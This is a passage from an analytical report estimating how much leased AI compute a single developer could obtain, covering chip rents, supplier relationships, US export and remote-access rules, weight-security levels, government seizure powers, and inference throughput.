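The surplus is harder to reconcile with the idea that a leading developer can always turn more chips into more revenue. If Anthropic could do that at any price, it would have kept the 50,000 H200s, which at $5 an hour would cost about $2.2 billion a year. It may have found cheaper compute. Its longer-term contracts commit it to $29.2 billion of compute in 2027, compared with $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The firm describes the SpaceX leases as a bridge that Anthropic needs until that capacity arrives, because customer demand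 has exceeded its long-term supply. On this reading, Anthropic returned the chips because of their price, not because it lacked customers.

### Is demand for tokens still outrunning supply?

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared the growth of the world's inference capacity with several indirect measures of demand. Capacity for a fixed model was growing about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens Google processed had been growing about tenfold a year, and so had the newsletter Exponential View's estimate of the total for all providers. If both trends continued for a year, demand would almost triple relative to supply.

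The levels are much less certain than the growth rates. To estimate how many tokens people might want at current prices, Epoch AI started from the heaviest users, software engineers:

1. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. That makes about 14 million daily users.
2. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If 25 of every 26 were input, each employee generated around 1 million output tokens a day.
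3. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That would buy about 25 million output tokens from a large open model.
4. Multiplying the 14 million users by 1 million and 25 million tokens gives roughly 14 to 350 trillion a day, or between 200 million and 4 billion per second.

This range overlaps so much with Epoch AI's supply estimate of 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second that we can't tell from the two whether there was a shortage in May. The two also aren't directly comparable, because the supply estimate assumes one large model and nobody knows how large the models behind today's traffic are.

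Tenfold growth in tokens also doesn't mean customers will pay ten times as much. Google's count includes the short summaries above its search results, which a small, cheap model can write. Token prices have also been falling, and people use more tokens when they get cheaper. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose by 48%. If Anthropic had paid market rents throughout, it would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens from each chip to keep rent at the same share of its revenue.

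The most a developer can bid for an hour of chip time is the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour multiplied by the price per token. Better software increases the number of tokens, while competition between developers lowers the price. A developer with no close rival could keep its prices up, so the outbidding argument works best for a monopolist, but the leading developers in late 2026 had close rivals.

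Epoch AI may have been right about demand despite the surplus. Rents rose strongly for five months after it published its figures, and a few weeks of falling prices are weak evidence of an annual trend. New chips arrive in large batches, while demand may grow more smoothly. JPMorgan estimated in June that chipmakers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Developers that expect those chips may be reluctant to sign long leases at autumn prices.

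### What a million chips would cost

At $2.88 an hour, which is well below late-2026 market prices, renting one million H100s for a year would cost

1,000,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.88 ≈ $25 billion

At the late-November market rents, the same rated speed would cost about $31 billion a year in B200s, $38 billion in B300s and $57 billion in H200s. These figures exclude any rise in rents that leasing this many chips might cause.

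That increase could be large because the number of working chips is almost fixed from one month to the next, so a developer that wants more must get other customers to use fewer. A small rise in rent is enough to make the customers who get the least value from their chips give them up. Each further group values its chips more, so the rent must keep rising.

A simple model gives an idea of how steep the rise is. Let *d*₀ be the developer's share of leasable compute at the start and *d* the share it wants. Let *ε* be the elasticity of other customers' demand, roughly the percentage by which they cut their use when rents rise by 1%. If supply is fixed and *ε* is constant, then

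new rent ÷ old rent = ((1 − *d*₀) ÷ (1 − *d*))^(1/*ε*)

OpenAI rented about 21% of the wide bloc's leasable compute at the end of 2025, so 20% is a realistic starting point. The table applies the formula to 8.1 million H100e with a starting rent of $2.88 an hour.

| Developer's share | H100e | Rent if *ε* = 1 | Cost per year | Rent if *ε* = 0.5 | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 million | $2.88 | $41 billion | $2.88 | $41 billion |
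| 40% | 3.2 million | $3.84 | $109 billion | $5.12 | $145 billion |
| 60% | 4.9 million | $5.76 | $245 billion | $11.52 | $490 billion |
| 80% | 6.5 million | $11.52 | $654 billion | $46.08 | $2.6 trillion |

Doubling its share from 20% to 40% would more than double the developer's bill, even in the milder case. The extra chips would effectively cost $4.80 an hour each, because the developer would also pay the higher rent on the chips it already had. Long contracts on those existing chips would delay that increase.

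The two elasticities are only illustrations, since nobody has published a reliable estimate for AI compute. Customers who run a chatbot for fun might leave after a small price increase, whereas a bank that depends on a model for fraud detection might pay almost any price. The formula also ignores new supply. The world's compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at that rate a developer that can wait can rent new chips without displacing other customers. The table is therefore most relevant to a developer that needs compute quickly.

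### Money and customers

Anthropic is the best-documented case of how much a leading developer can spend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the company's share-sale prospectus that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. The remaining $131 billion would pay for the 40% share in the milder case for a little over a year, or the 60% share for about six months. The share sale in November brought in tens of billions more. A developer could therefore start a bidding war with investors' money, but it would need revenue from customers to keep going.

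That revenue can grow quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute was expected to rise from around $3 billion to $6 billion in the next quarter. Customers do need time to decide, but in this case many of them decided within three months.

Customers can also leave quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes its suppliers fixed sums while its customers can leave whenever they like. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 25 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. A developer that tried to rent most of the market would need even larger commitments, and it could be unable to pay for its chips if a competitor released a better model.

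Suppliers sometimes lend developers the money to lease chips. Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's TPUs, agreed to finance Anthropic's chip rent with $42 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it comes due. Such loans let a developer bid with money it doesn't yet have, as long as suppliers are confident in its future revenue.

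### Owners that also build models

A developer renting chips across a bloc will mostly deal with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which build AI models of their own. A cloud company without its own models rents out a chip whenever the rent exceeds the cost of providing it. One with its own models also has to consider what it could earn by using the chip itself, and how much business it would lose by helping a rival grow.

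So far these owners have usually chosen to rent out their chips. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed commitments of $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (2026). These three commitments were about a third of a total that could reach $750 billion. At least another $160 billion was for TPUs, which Google designs, through Broadcom. Google, a direct competitor, therefore designs or owns a large part of the hardware Anthropic has ordered.

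Google and Amazon have a further reason to rent to Anthropic because they own shares in it. When Anthropic wins a customer from Google's Gemini, Google loses the sale but recovers some of the value through rent and its shares. Investment can also give a supplier influence. Rijo reports that Google may make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, while Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%.

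Cloud owners may become less willing to lease chips to a developer that pulls far ahead. If Google expected Anthropic to take over its search business, it would probably keep more TPUs for itself, whatever rent Anthropic offered. No owner has faced that choice yet. Developers seem to be preparing for that possibility by depending less on any one supplier. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own datacentres.

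#### Exclusive deals and first refusal

Contracts can stop a developer from renting elsewhere, even when another owner has chips to offer. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. The companies then replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to let Microsoft bid to supply any new capacity before going to a competitor. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon.

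An exclusive lease can also shut out other customers, as Anthropic's agreement for Colossus 1 did by covering the entire site. In a count across a bloc, exclusivity that binds a developer lowers *d* for that developer, while a lease that shuts out other customers raises *d* for the tenant and lowers it for everyone else.

#### Competition authorities

Regulators have mainly examined whether cloud companies have too much influence over developers. A January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission covered the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. It found that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services, and that the partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships and decided, between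 September 2024 and March 2025, that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules.

A developer that rented most of a bloc's compute could deprive competitors of chips without owning any datacentres or merging with anyone. Authorities in the United States and Europe can act against a dominant company that deliberately shuts out its rivals. But buying a lot of a scarce input to serve customers is normally lawful, and an investigation could take years. Competition law is therefore more likely to discourage hoarding than to prevent a sudden expansion.

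### How large a share one developer could get

The 2026 evidence suggests that a developer grows mainly by renting new or underused capacity. If the leasable stock multiplies by *g* in a year, and the developer wins a share *w* of the new chips while keeping its old ones, its share at the end of the year is

*d* = *d*₀ ÷ *g* + *w* × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*)

If a developer starts with 20% of the stock (*d*₀ = 20%) and the stock triples, winning 30% of the new chips would raise its share to 27%. Its compute would quadruple, roughly matching OpenAI's growth in 2025, when the world's compute tripled. Winning half of the new chips would raise the developer's share to 40%, and it would need 65% of them to hold half of the stock.

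A developer with a much better model could probably outpace OpenAI's 2025 growth. But its competitors have already signed for much of the capacity that suppliers will deliver over the next few years, and winning half of what remained would push rents up sharply. The central estimate is therefore 30%. The lower end of the range, 15%, is about Anthropic's share at the end of 2025. The upper end, 50%, would require owners to keep renting to a company that was overtaking them, and other developers to give up chips they had already reserved.

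## What do national security rules remove from the total?

For a US developer that sells its model commercially, the national security rules in force in December 2026 remove about 7% of the 8.1 million H100e for hire in the wide bloc. The loss could be about 70% if the government required strong protection for the model weights, and almost 90% if it ran the model itself at a few guarded sites. These last two figures depend mainly on assumptions, because no government has done either with a leading model.

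### How long would a model stay confined?

If a government kept AGI on its own project's machines, as Stewart Hunter and Taylor expected in *Counting AGIs*, leasing would add nothing to the count.

The reader who had disputed their view of competition accepted that a government might be this cautious and that a company might make the same choice, but expected the confinement to last only a few months. Unless the project did something decisive in that time, the weights would leak, a rival would build a similar model, or the owner would start renting chips to earn more money.

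The reply was that the period might be much longer, because progress could stall at about the human level, governments could pause development, or a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips. The reader answered that such events would delay the next model but wouldn't stop the current one from running on existing chips. That seems right for a stall or a war, but a government strong enough to pause training could also restrict where finished models run.

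Nobody can calculate how long a restriction would last, and opinions differ. It is easier to estimate how much compute the restriction would remove while in force, because each kind of rule affects different chips.

### The quantity caps that never applied

Export controls apply to companies that sell or ship chips. They affect a developer indirectly, by determining which foreign datacentres can get chips and on what conditions. The most ambitious US plan of this kind was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its rule divided the world into three tiers:

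- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, faced no limit on quantity.
- Most other countries could each import a fixed amount of computing power from 2025 to 2027.
- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo could import almost nothing.

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. The rule capped each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

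Several exceptions loosened the caps. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes one for small orders that let each recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies could also apply for approved status, after which their chips no longer counted against the host country's cap, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security. The largest American cloud companies could seek a status that let them keep up to 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country and 25% in all of them together.

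The five American hyperscalers had about 11.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and 25% of that would have been 2.8 million. All the hosts in the wide bloc but outside the allied bloc had only about 1.1 million in total. The caps would therefore have done little to limit a developer renting from the hyperscalers, and would mainly have restricted local cloud companies.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, disputes the argument that the rule mattered little because most capacity was already in the top tier, noting that the AI plans of Malaysia, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates depended on importing more chips. Both claims can be true, because a loss that is large for Malaysia can be small relative to a US developer's total.

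The caps never took effect, so an estimate for 2026 has no reason to subtract them. Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), and the Commerce Department announced that month that it would withdraw the rule.

### Export licences since November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) made the repeal formal on 19 November 2026. The new rule sets no caps by country. A site's location, ownership and customers now determine whether it needs a US licence to receive advanced chips.

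| Location of the site | Does the shipment need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Allied bloc | Generally no, unless the site will provide a lot of compute to Chinese companies |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except when the chips go to a US-based company and the seller reports the shipment |
| Gulf states such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Yes |

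The bureau added the five countries in the second row to the list because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to end up with someone else. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, well above most earlier estimates of smuggling.

The exception for US-based companies preserves much of the compute a US developer would want to lease. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Google were already building the next round of AI capacity in Malaysia. They can keep building there, while a Malaysian or Singaporean cloud company has to wait for a licence. American companies will probably own a growing share of the region's chips.

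The licence requirement leaves existing chips where they are, so it removes nothing from the count for the end of 2025. Its effect on later years is probably small too. The hosts outside the allied bloc have about 7% of the world's running compute. If the five countries have half of that, and non-American companies own half of the compute in those countries, the requirement affects sites with less than 2% of the world total. Chips that can't go to Johor can still go to Texas, so unless chipmakers cut production, export rules mostly change where chips run without reducing the world's supply.

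#### Terms for the Gulf

The rule is stricter for Gulf sites. A guest on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* recalls that the United States put the UAE and Saudi Arabia under licence requirements in 2023. The exception for American companies doesn't cover those two countries, so Microsoft needs a licence to install chips in Abu Dhabi but not in Johor.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. If each GB300 counts as one B300, the two approvals together cover

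70,000 × 2.53 ≈ 177,000 H100e

That is just over 1% of the wide bloc's running compute. Construction is unlikely to be the main obstacle to adding more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a datacentre in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, though they warn that war in the region could cause delays. How much compute a developer can lease in the Gulf in 2028 will depend heavily on how many licences the US government grants.

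### Chinese tenants in Southeast Asia

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent one in Malaysia. Export rules covered the shipment of chips but placed few limits on who could use them over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad.

The November rule requires a licence when a seller knows that its chips will go to a datacentre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP:

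12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A Chinese start-up could still rent 500 H100s in Johor without the datacentre needing a licence, but to rent 5,000 it would need a datacentre willing to apply for one. Splitting the order among ten buildings would not avoid the licence requirement if the buildings shared work as one system, because the rule counts linked datacentres together. Using separate, unlinked buildings might avoid it, but the chips would then be much less useful for training a large model, though still suitable for running a small one.

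The rule also covers chips delivered before it was introduced. A datacentre owner that bought chips for a Japanese customer needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese one later. An owner that was already serving Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. If it does neither, it faces "future export restrictions" and so risks losing its supply of new chips.

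Some Chinese tenants can stay because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show. ByteDance, which rents the large Oracle cluster in Johor, runs one of the world's biggest recommender systems, but outsiders don't know how much of the cluster is used for it. The bureau will also consider licence applications case by case.

Nvidia had already started to impose its own limits. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that the company's overseas cloud partners had to reserve at least 51% of their chips for customers from outside China. A site could therefore have rented up to 49% of its chips to Chinese companies, so the government's threshold is far stricter for any large datacentre.

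The rule is interim and could still change. It is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and Congress is considering a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act.

#### Does the rule free capacity for others?

The rule probably frees some compute, though much less than the full million H100e. The bureau hasn't said how much compute the rule affects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), and ChinaTalk found that none of the four major American cloud companies would say what share of their compute serves Chinese customers. A rough calculation follows.

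1. Start with ChinaTalk's 1.03 million H100e.
2. Remove chips in American datacentres. The rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it seems not to apply to chips that never leave the United States. If these are a fifth of the total, about 820,000 remain.
3. Remove recommender systems, small rentals and tenants that get licences. If these account for half, about 410,000 remain.

Both fractions are guesses, and a reasonable range for the result is 200,000 to 800,000. The central figure is about equal to the estimate for all on-demand compute in the wide bloc, so even this much could noticeably affect rents.

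These chips are already counted among the 8.1 million for hire, as compute committed to Chinese customers, so the rule doesn't raise *h*. It makes part of the leasable total available in early 2027 instead of years later, when the contracts would have ended. ChinaTalk presumes that American customers could use the same datacentres, and the owners seem eager for their business. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the head of Liquid Compute, which trades computing capacity, as saying that Asian datacentres were "trying to broker it into the US". Parekh reports that SemiAnalysis also expects more chips to become available in the United States as sellers redirect them from Asia.

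SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If those deals would have lasted three years at $3 per H100e-hour, they covered

$12.58 billion ÷ (3 × 8,760 × $3) ≈ 160,000 H100e

That is a little below the range above, as expected two weeks into a 90-day period. Some of the deals may have been for chips not yet installed, so the match isn't strong evidence.

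The rule may also reduce how much gets built. In *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026), a former manager of a Malaysian datacentre project says that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He says operators reserved electricity far ahead of demand, half of it for Chinese clients. Malaysia's 117 datacentres have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, not far below Europe 2031's figure of 30 gigawatts for all the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. Most of Malaysia's figure must therefore be for ordinary computing or for machines that don't exist yet. One former manager's guess is thin evidence, but a property consultant in Johor says lenders have also become warier of projects that depend on Chinese customers.

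A Chinese developer is worse off in either case. Chinese companies together had about 3 million H100e at home and abroad, and losing 410,000 would reduce that by 14%.

### Copying the weights to someone else's machines

A developer that leases a datacentre has to put the model weights there. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but the chips have to work with the decrypted weights. If a developer leases 50 sites, someone could steal the whole model from any of them.

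US export law no longer specifically restricts where those copies go. The diffusion rule would have controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 1e26 operations. GPT-6 Astra used about nine times that much. Cloud companies would also have been expected to ask customers training such a model whether they planned to export it. As Morrison Foerster notes, the November rule deleted the export category for weights, so in practice the developer decides how much security a site needs.

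*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The last column below is a rough estimate of how much of the wide bloc's leasable compute could meet each level within about a year.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Leasable compute that might qualify (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
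| SL1 | Amateurs | 8.1 million H100e |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort | 7.7 million |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | 6.5 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 2.3 million |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | Almost none |

No public list shows which security level each datacentre meets, so these estimates use ownership as a proxy for it. The hyperscalers kept roughly half of their 11.4 million H100e for themselves, which leaves 5.7 million for hire. Adding CoreWeave's fleet of about 800,000 gives the 6.5 million for SL3. These companies have large security teams and already host sensitive data for banks and governments, which makes SL3 plausible but doesn't show that they have reached it. The figure for SL2 assumes that 5% of leasable compute is at sites with security too weak for any serious developer.

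The drop at SL4 comes from two further assumptions. The first is that only sites in the United States qualify, which leaves about 4.6 million of the hyperscalers' 5.7 million. The second is that owners could isolate half of this within a year. At an ordinary cloud site, thousands of customers share networks and management software, and the owner's technicians can physically access any machine. To keep out a foreign intelligence service, the owner would have to clear whole buildings of other tenants, vet the staff and cut most outside connections. A lease like Anthropic's for all of Colossus 1 makes this easier because there is only one tenant to protect.

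Newer chips protect data somewhat better. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU with confidential computing, which prevents the machine's owner from reading the data on the chip through ordinary software. The older A100s that customers have rented until 2029 lack this feature. It is also weaker against a skilled attacker who can physically open the server, and foreign intelligence services can recruit datacentre staff.

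So far the leading developers have accepted these risks. Anthropic runs its Claude models on machines belonging to Amazon, Google and SpaceX, two of which compete with it directly. Strict weight security would depart sharply from normal practice, and a developer would have little commercial reason to adopt it unless customers or the government insisted.

SL4 would also make small sites less worth leasing. A guarded site needs its own staff, inspections and network whether it has 2,000 chips or 200,000, so security would cost more per chip at a small site than at a large campus. Inference can usually run at many scattered sites, which is one of its advantages over training, but under SL4 a developer would drop the small ones first.

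### What host governments keep for themselves

A country can decide who uses the datacentres on its soil, whatever the lease says. So far the host countries in the wide bloc have mostly used this power to support American rules. After the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, Malaysia told its datacentre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them, Mustaffa reports. The government had already said that datacentres must comply with the US chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). An American developer leasing in Malaysia is therefore less likely to lose its site because of another tenant.

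A government can also reserve compute for its own researchers and companies. Europe does this with its public supercomputers, but they are too small to affect the count. The European Union has planned much bigger "AI gigafactories" and received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a year later nobody had begun construction. The gigafactories would reduce a developer's options only if they used chips and electricity that commercial datacentres could otherwise have had.

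Governments may have reserved a larger amount of compute in the projects Nvidia calls sovereign AI, which made up about 15% of its datacentre revenue in 2025. Since Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's compute, and chipmakers sold more than 10 million H100e that year, sovereign projects probably received around 1 million. Allowing for the usual deployment lag, perhaps 800,000 of these were running at the end of the year. Private companies own most of the sites and presumably rent to anyone. No source gives the share that governments have reserved, but if it is a quarter, a foreign developer loses 200,000 H100e, or 9% of the 2.3 million for hire outside the United States. Some of these chips may already be counted in the captive total.

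Requirements for local control usually leave compute in the total but limit which customers it can serve. France's SecNumCloud certificate, for example, is for cloud services that handle sensitive data. To qualify, a cloud company must have its head office in the European Union and limit non-European ownership. An American developer could still lease a Microsoft datacentre near Paris, but it couldn't use that site to serve a French ministry that insists on the certificate. To do that, the developer would have to lease from a certified company or let one run the model.

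The United States also reserves chips for its own market. In January 2026, it set terms for selling some advanced chips to China that limited shipments of each product to half the quantity sold to customers in the United States. The terms, published in the Federal Register, also bar sellers from diverting manufacturing capacity away from American orders. If the United States extended such terms to allies, the compute in the bloc's other countries would grow more slowly, but most of the chips they didn't receive would be available to the developer in the United States.

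### When the government takes the chips

In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main legal tool for taking over compute. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defence and fulfil them before other orders. It also lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities. Under such an order, Amazon might have to give a defence project 100,000 chips next week and stop other customers' jobs to do so.

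This power can help or hurt a developer. If the government backs the developer's model, the developer could also use captive compute, and the relevant total for the United States rises from the 5.8 million H100e for hire to the 11.5 million running. If the government wants the chips for something else, the developer loses them. If the government took a tenth of all running compute in the country, it would have about 1.15 million H100e, roughly as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If it took them all from chips for hire, the developer and everyone else would have 20% less to rent.

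The Act doesn't apply to a datacentre in Norway simply because the developer is American, though the US government could put pressure on an American owner of the datacentre. Companies can challenge an order in court, and most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The Act's best-known use in AI was a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers to report their largest training runs and clusters. This gave the government information but no chips, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

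#### Shutting one developer out

A government can also try to isolate a developer. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that two courts have reached different conclusions. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, agreeing that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

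The designation limits the use of Anthropic's products in defence work. Anthropic still made large compute deals to rent chips during 2026, so the designation has not reduced this kind of estimate so far.

A broader order could remove almost all the compute available to a single developer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell services to the Pentagon. If the government made them choose between that business and Anthropic's, they might drop Anthropic, which owns very little hardware itself. The chips would stay in the bloc's total, and other developers could rent them. Courts might well block such an order, but the developer could lose months of access while they considered it.

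### Three regimes

The table shows how much of the wide bloc's 8.1 million H100e for hire would remain usable under three sets of rules. Every amount in it is an assumption or depends on one.

| Regime | What it rules out | Compute left (H100e) | Share removed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commerce | Sites with poor security (400,000, assumed) and national reserves (200,000, assumed) | 7.5 million | 7% | 3% to 15% |
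| Tight security | All foreign sites (2.3 million), smaller clouds in the US (1.2 million) and half of the rest (assumed) | 2.3 million | 72% | 50% to 90% |
| State-run project | Everything except a few guarded campuses (number and size assumed) | 1 million | 88% | 80% to 95% |

The first row reflects the law as of December 2026, which let a US developer lease almost anywhere in the wide bloc. A developer that trusted small foreign clouds would lose less than 7%, and one that avoided the Gulf and Southeast Asia would lose more.

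Under tight security rules, the amount of compute left for hire depends mostly on how much of their American capacity the hyperscalers could isolate. If they and CoreWeave could each isolate 80%, about half of the compute for hire would remain, compared with about a tenth if they could isolate only 20%. Allowing sites in allied countries to qualify on the same terms would add less, perhaps 300,000 H100e, because the hyperscalers keep most of their chips in the United States.

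Stewart Hunter and Taylor had the state-run project in mind. Three developers' main sites show how large it could be. Anthropic's campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, SpaceX's two Memphis sites had 554,000, and OpenAI's Abilene site had 510,000 a few months later. A government that took over all of these sites would have about 1.5 million H100e, which sets the lower end of the range for the share removed. If it took over only one developer's main site, it would have about 500,000. If the government instead put speed ahead of secrecy and used its powers over captive compute, it could have more than the 8.1 million, so there would be no net reduction.

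To include these rules in the formula for obtainable compute, let *s* be the share of leasable compute that they leave usable:

obtainable compute = *S* × *r* × *b* × *h* × *s* × *d*

Under ordinary commerce, *s* is 0.93 and the earlier estimate of 30% for *d* still applies, but that estimate doesn't apply under the other two regimes. Thirty percent of 2.3 million H100e is about 700,000, less than half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, and a government that had secured those sites for one model would probably not leave the other 70% to competitors. For a state-run project, *d* should be close to 1. For tight security, it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, depending on how many developers the government approves.

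The length of the confinement matters as much as its severity. If a state-run project kept its model on guarded sites for three months and then allowed ordinary leasing, the average share removed over the first year would be

(3 × 88% + 9 × 7%) ÷ 12 ≈ 27%

With nine months of confinement, the figure would be 68%. This assumes that leasing starts at full scale on the day the restriction ends. In practice, the developer would still have to find the chips and sign leases for them.

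## How much inference would the leased chips deliver?

A million leased H100e running a large open model on short requests could probably produce about 290 million output tokens per second at the busiest time of day and 190 million on average. The peak figure could range from about 100 million to 930 million, mainly because Epoch AI's calculation for the newest chips gives about four times what benchmarks have measured. Long prompts can cut output by a factor of 40.

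### Why scattered and older chips can serve a model

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and have to combine their results every few seconds, so one slow chip or link delays the rest. Inference divides into separate requests, so a developer can load the weights onto one group of chips in Ohio and another in Osaka, and the two groups don't need to communicate. Engineers call each loaded set of weights an instance. One instance answers many requests at once, so it counts as many "copies" in the 2024 formula.

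Getting the weights to a new site is quick. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters and takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Over a modest link of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

500 gigabytes × 8 bits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 400 seconds

Memory is a harder limit, because a model's weights must fit in the combined memory of chips joined by fast links, with room left for the requests. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports that four B200s are enough for K2.6, while H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, need a full server of eight. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits each take up 1.4 terabytes, more than eight H200s can hold. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found in August 2026 that Hopper chips such as the H200 served it poorly, partly because of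 its size and partly because nobody had written the software to spread it efficiently over 32 of them. A server worth leasing for one model may therefore be nearly useless for its successor.

Users also expect answers at a reasonable speed. Epoch AI assumes a minimum of 35 tokens, or about 26 words, per second for each user. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that a typical company selling access to the DeepSeek R1 model delivered about that speed.

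### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store their intermediate results in memory. In the second, called decode, they write the answer one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the model. Epoch AI estimated the time for each stage with a simple rule:

time ≈ the longer of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

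The example is one rack of 72 linked GB200s, a version of the B200, serving K2.6. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The rack can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can fetch data from their own memory, is 576 terabytes per second.

1. Reading the prompt, arithmetic: K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, and each of those needs a multiplication and an addition. That takes 8,000 × 2 × 32 billion ÷ (7.2 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones, raises it to about 1 millisecond per request.
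2. Reading the prompt, memory: Fetching the weights takes 500 gigabytes ÷ 576 terabytes per second ≈ 0.87 milliseconds, however many prompts the rack reads together. Storing each prompt's intermediate results, about 280 megabytes, adds almost nothing.
3. Writing the answer, arithmetic: The 1,000 tokens take about 0.5 milliseconds per request. (Epoch AI's article also gives 0.3, but its total uses 0.5.)
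4. Writing the answer, memory: The rack has to fetch the weights again for every token, which takes 1,000 × 0.87 ≈ 868 milliseconds. All the requests in progress share that time. Fetching each request's own stored results adds 0.5 milliseconds per request.

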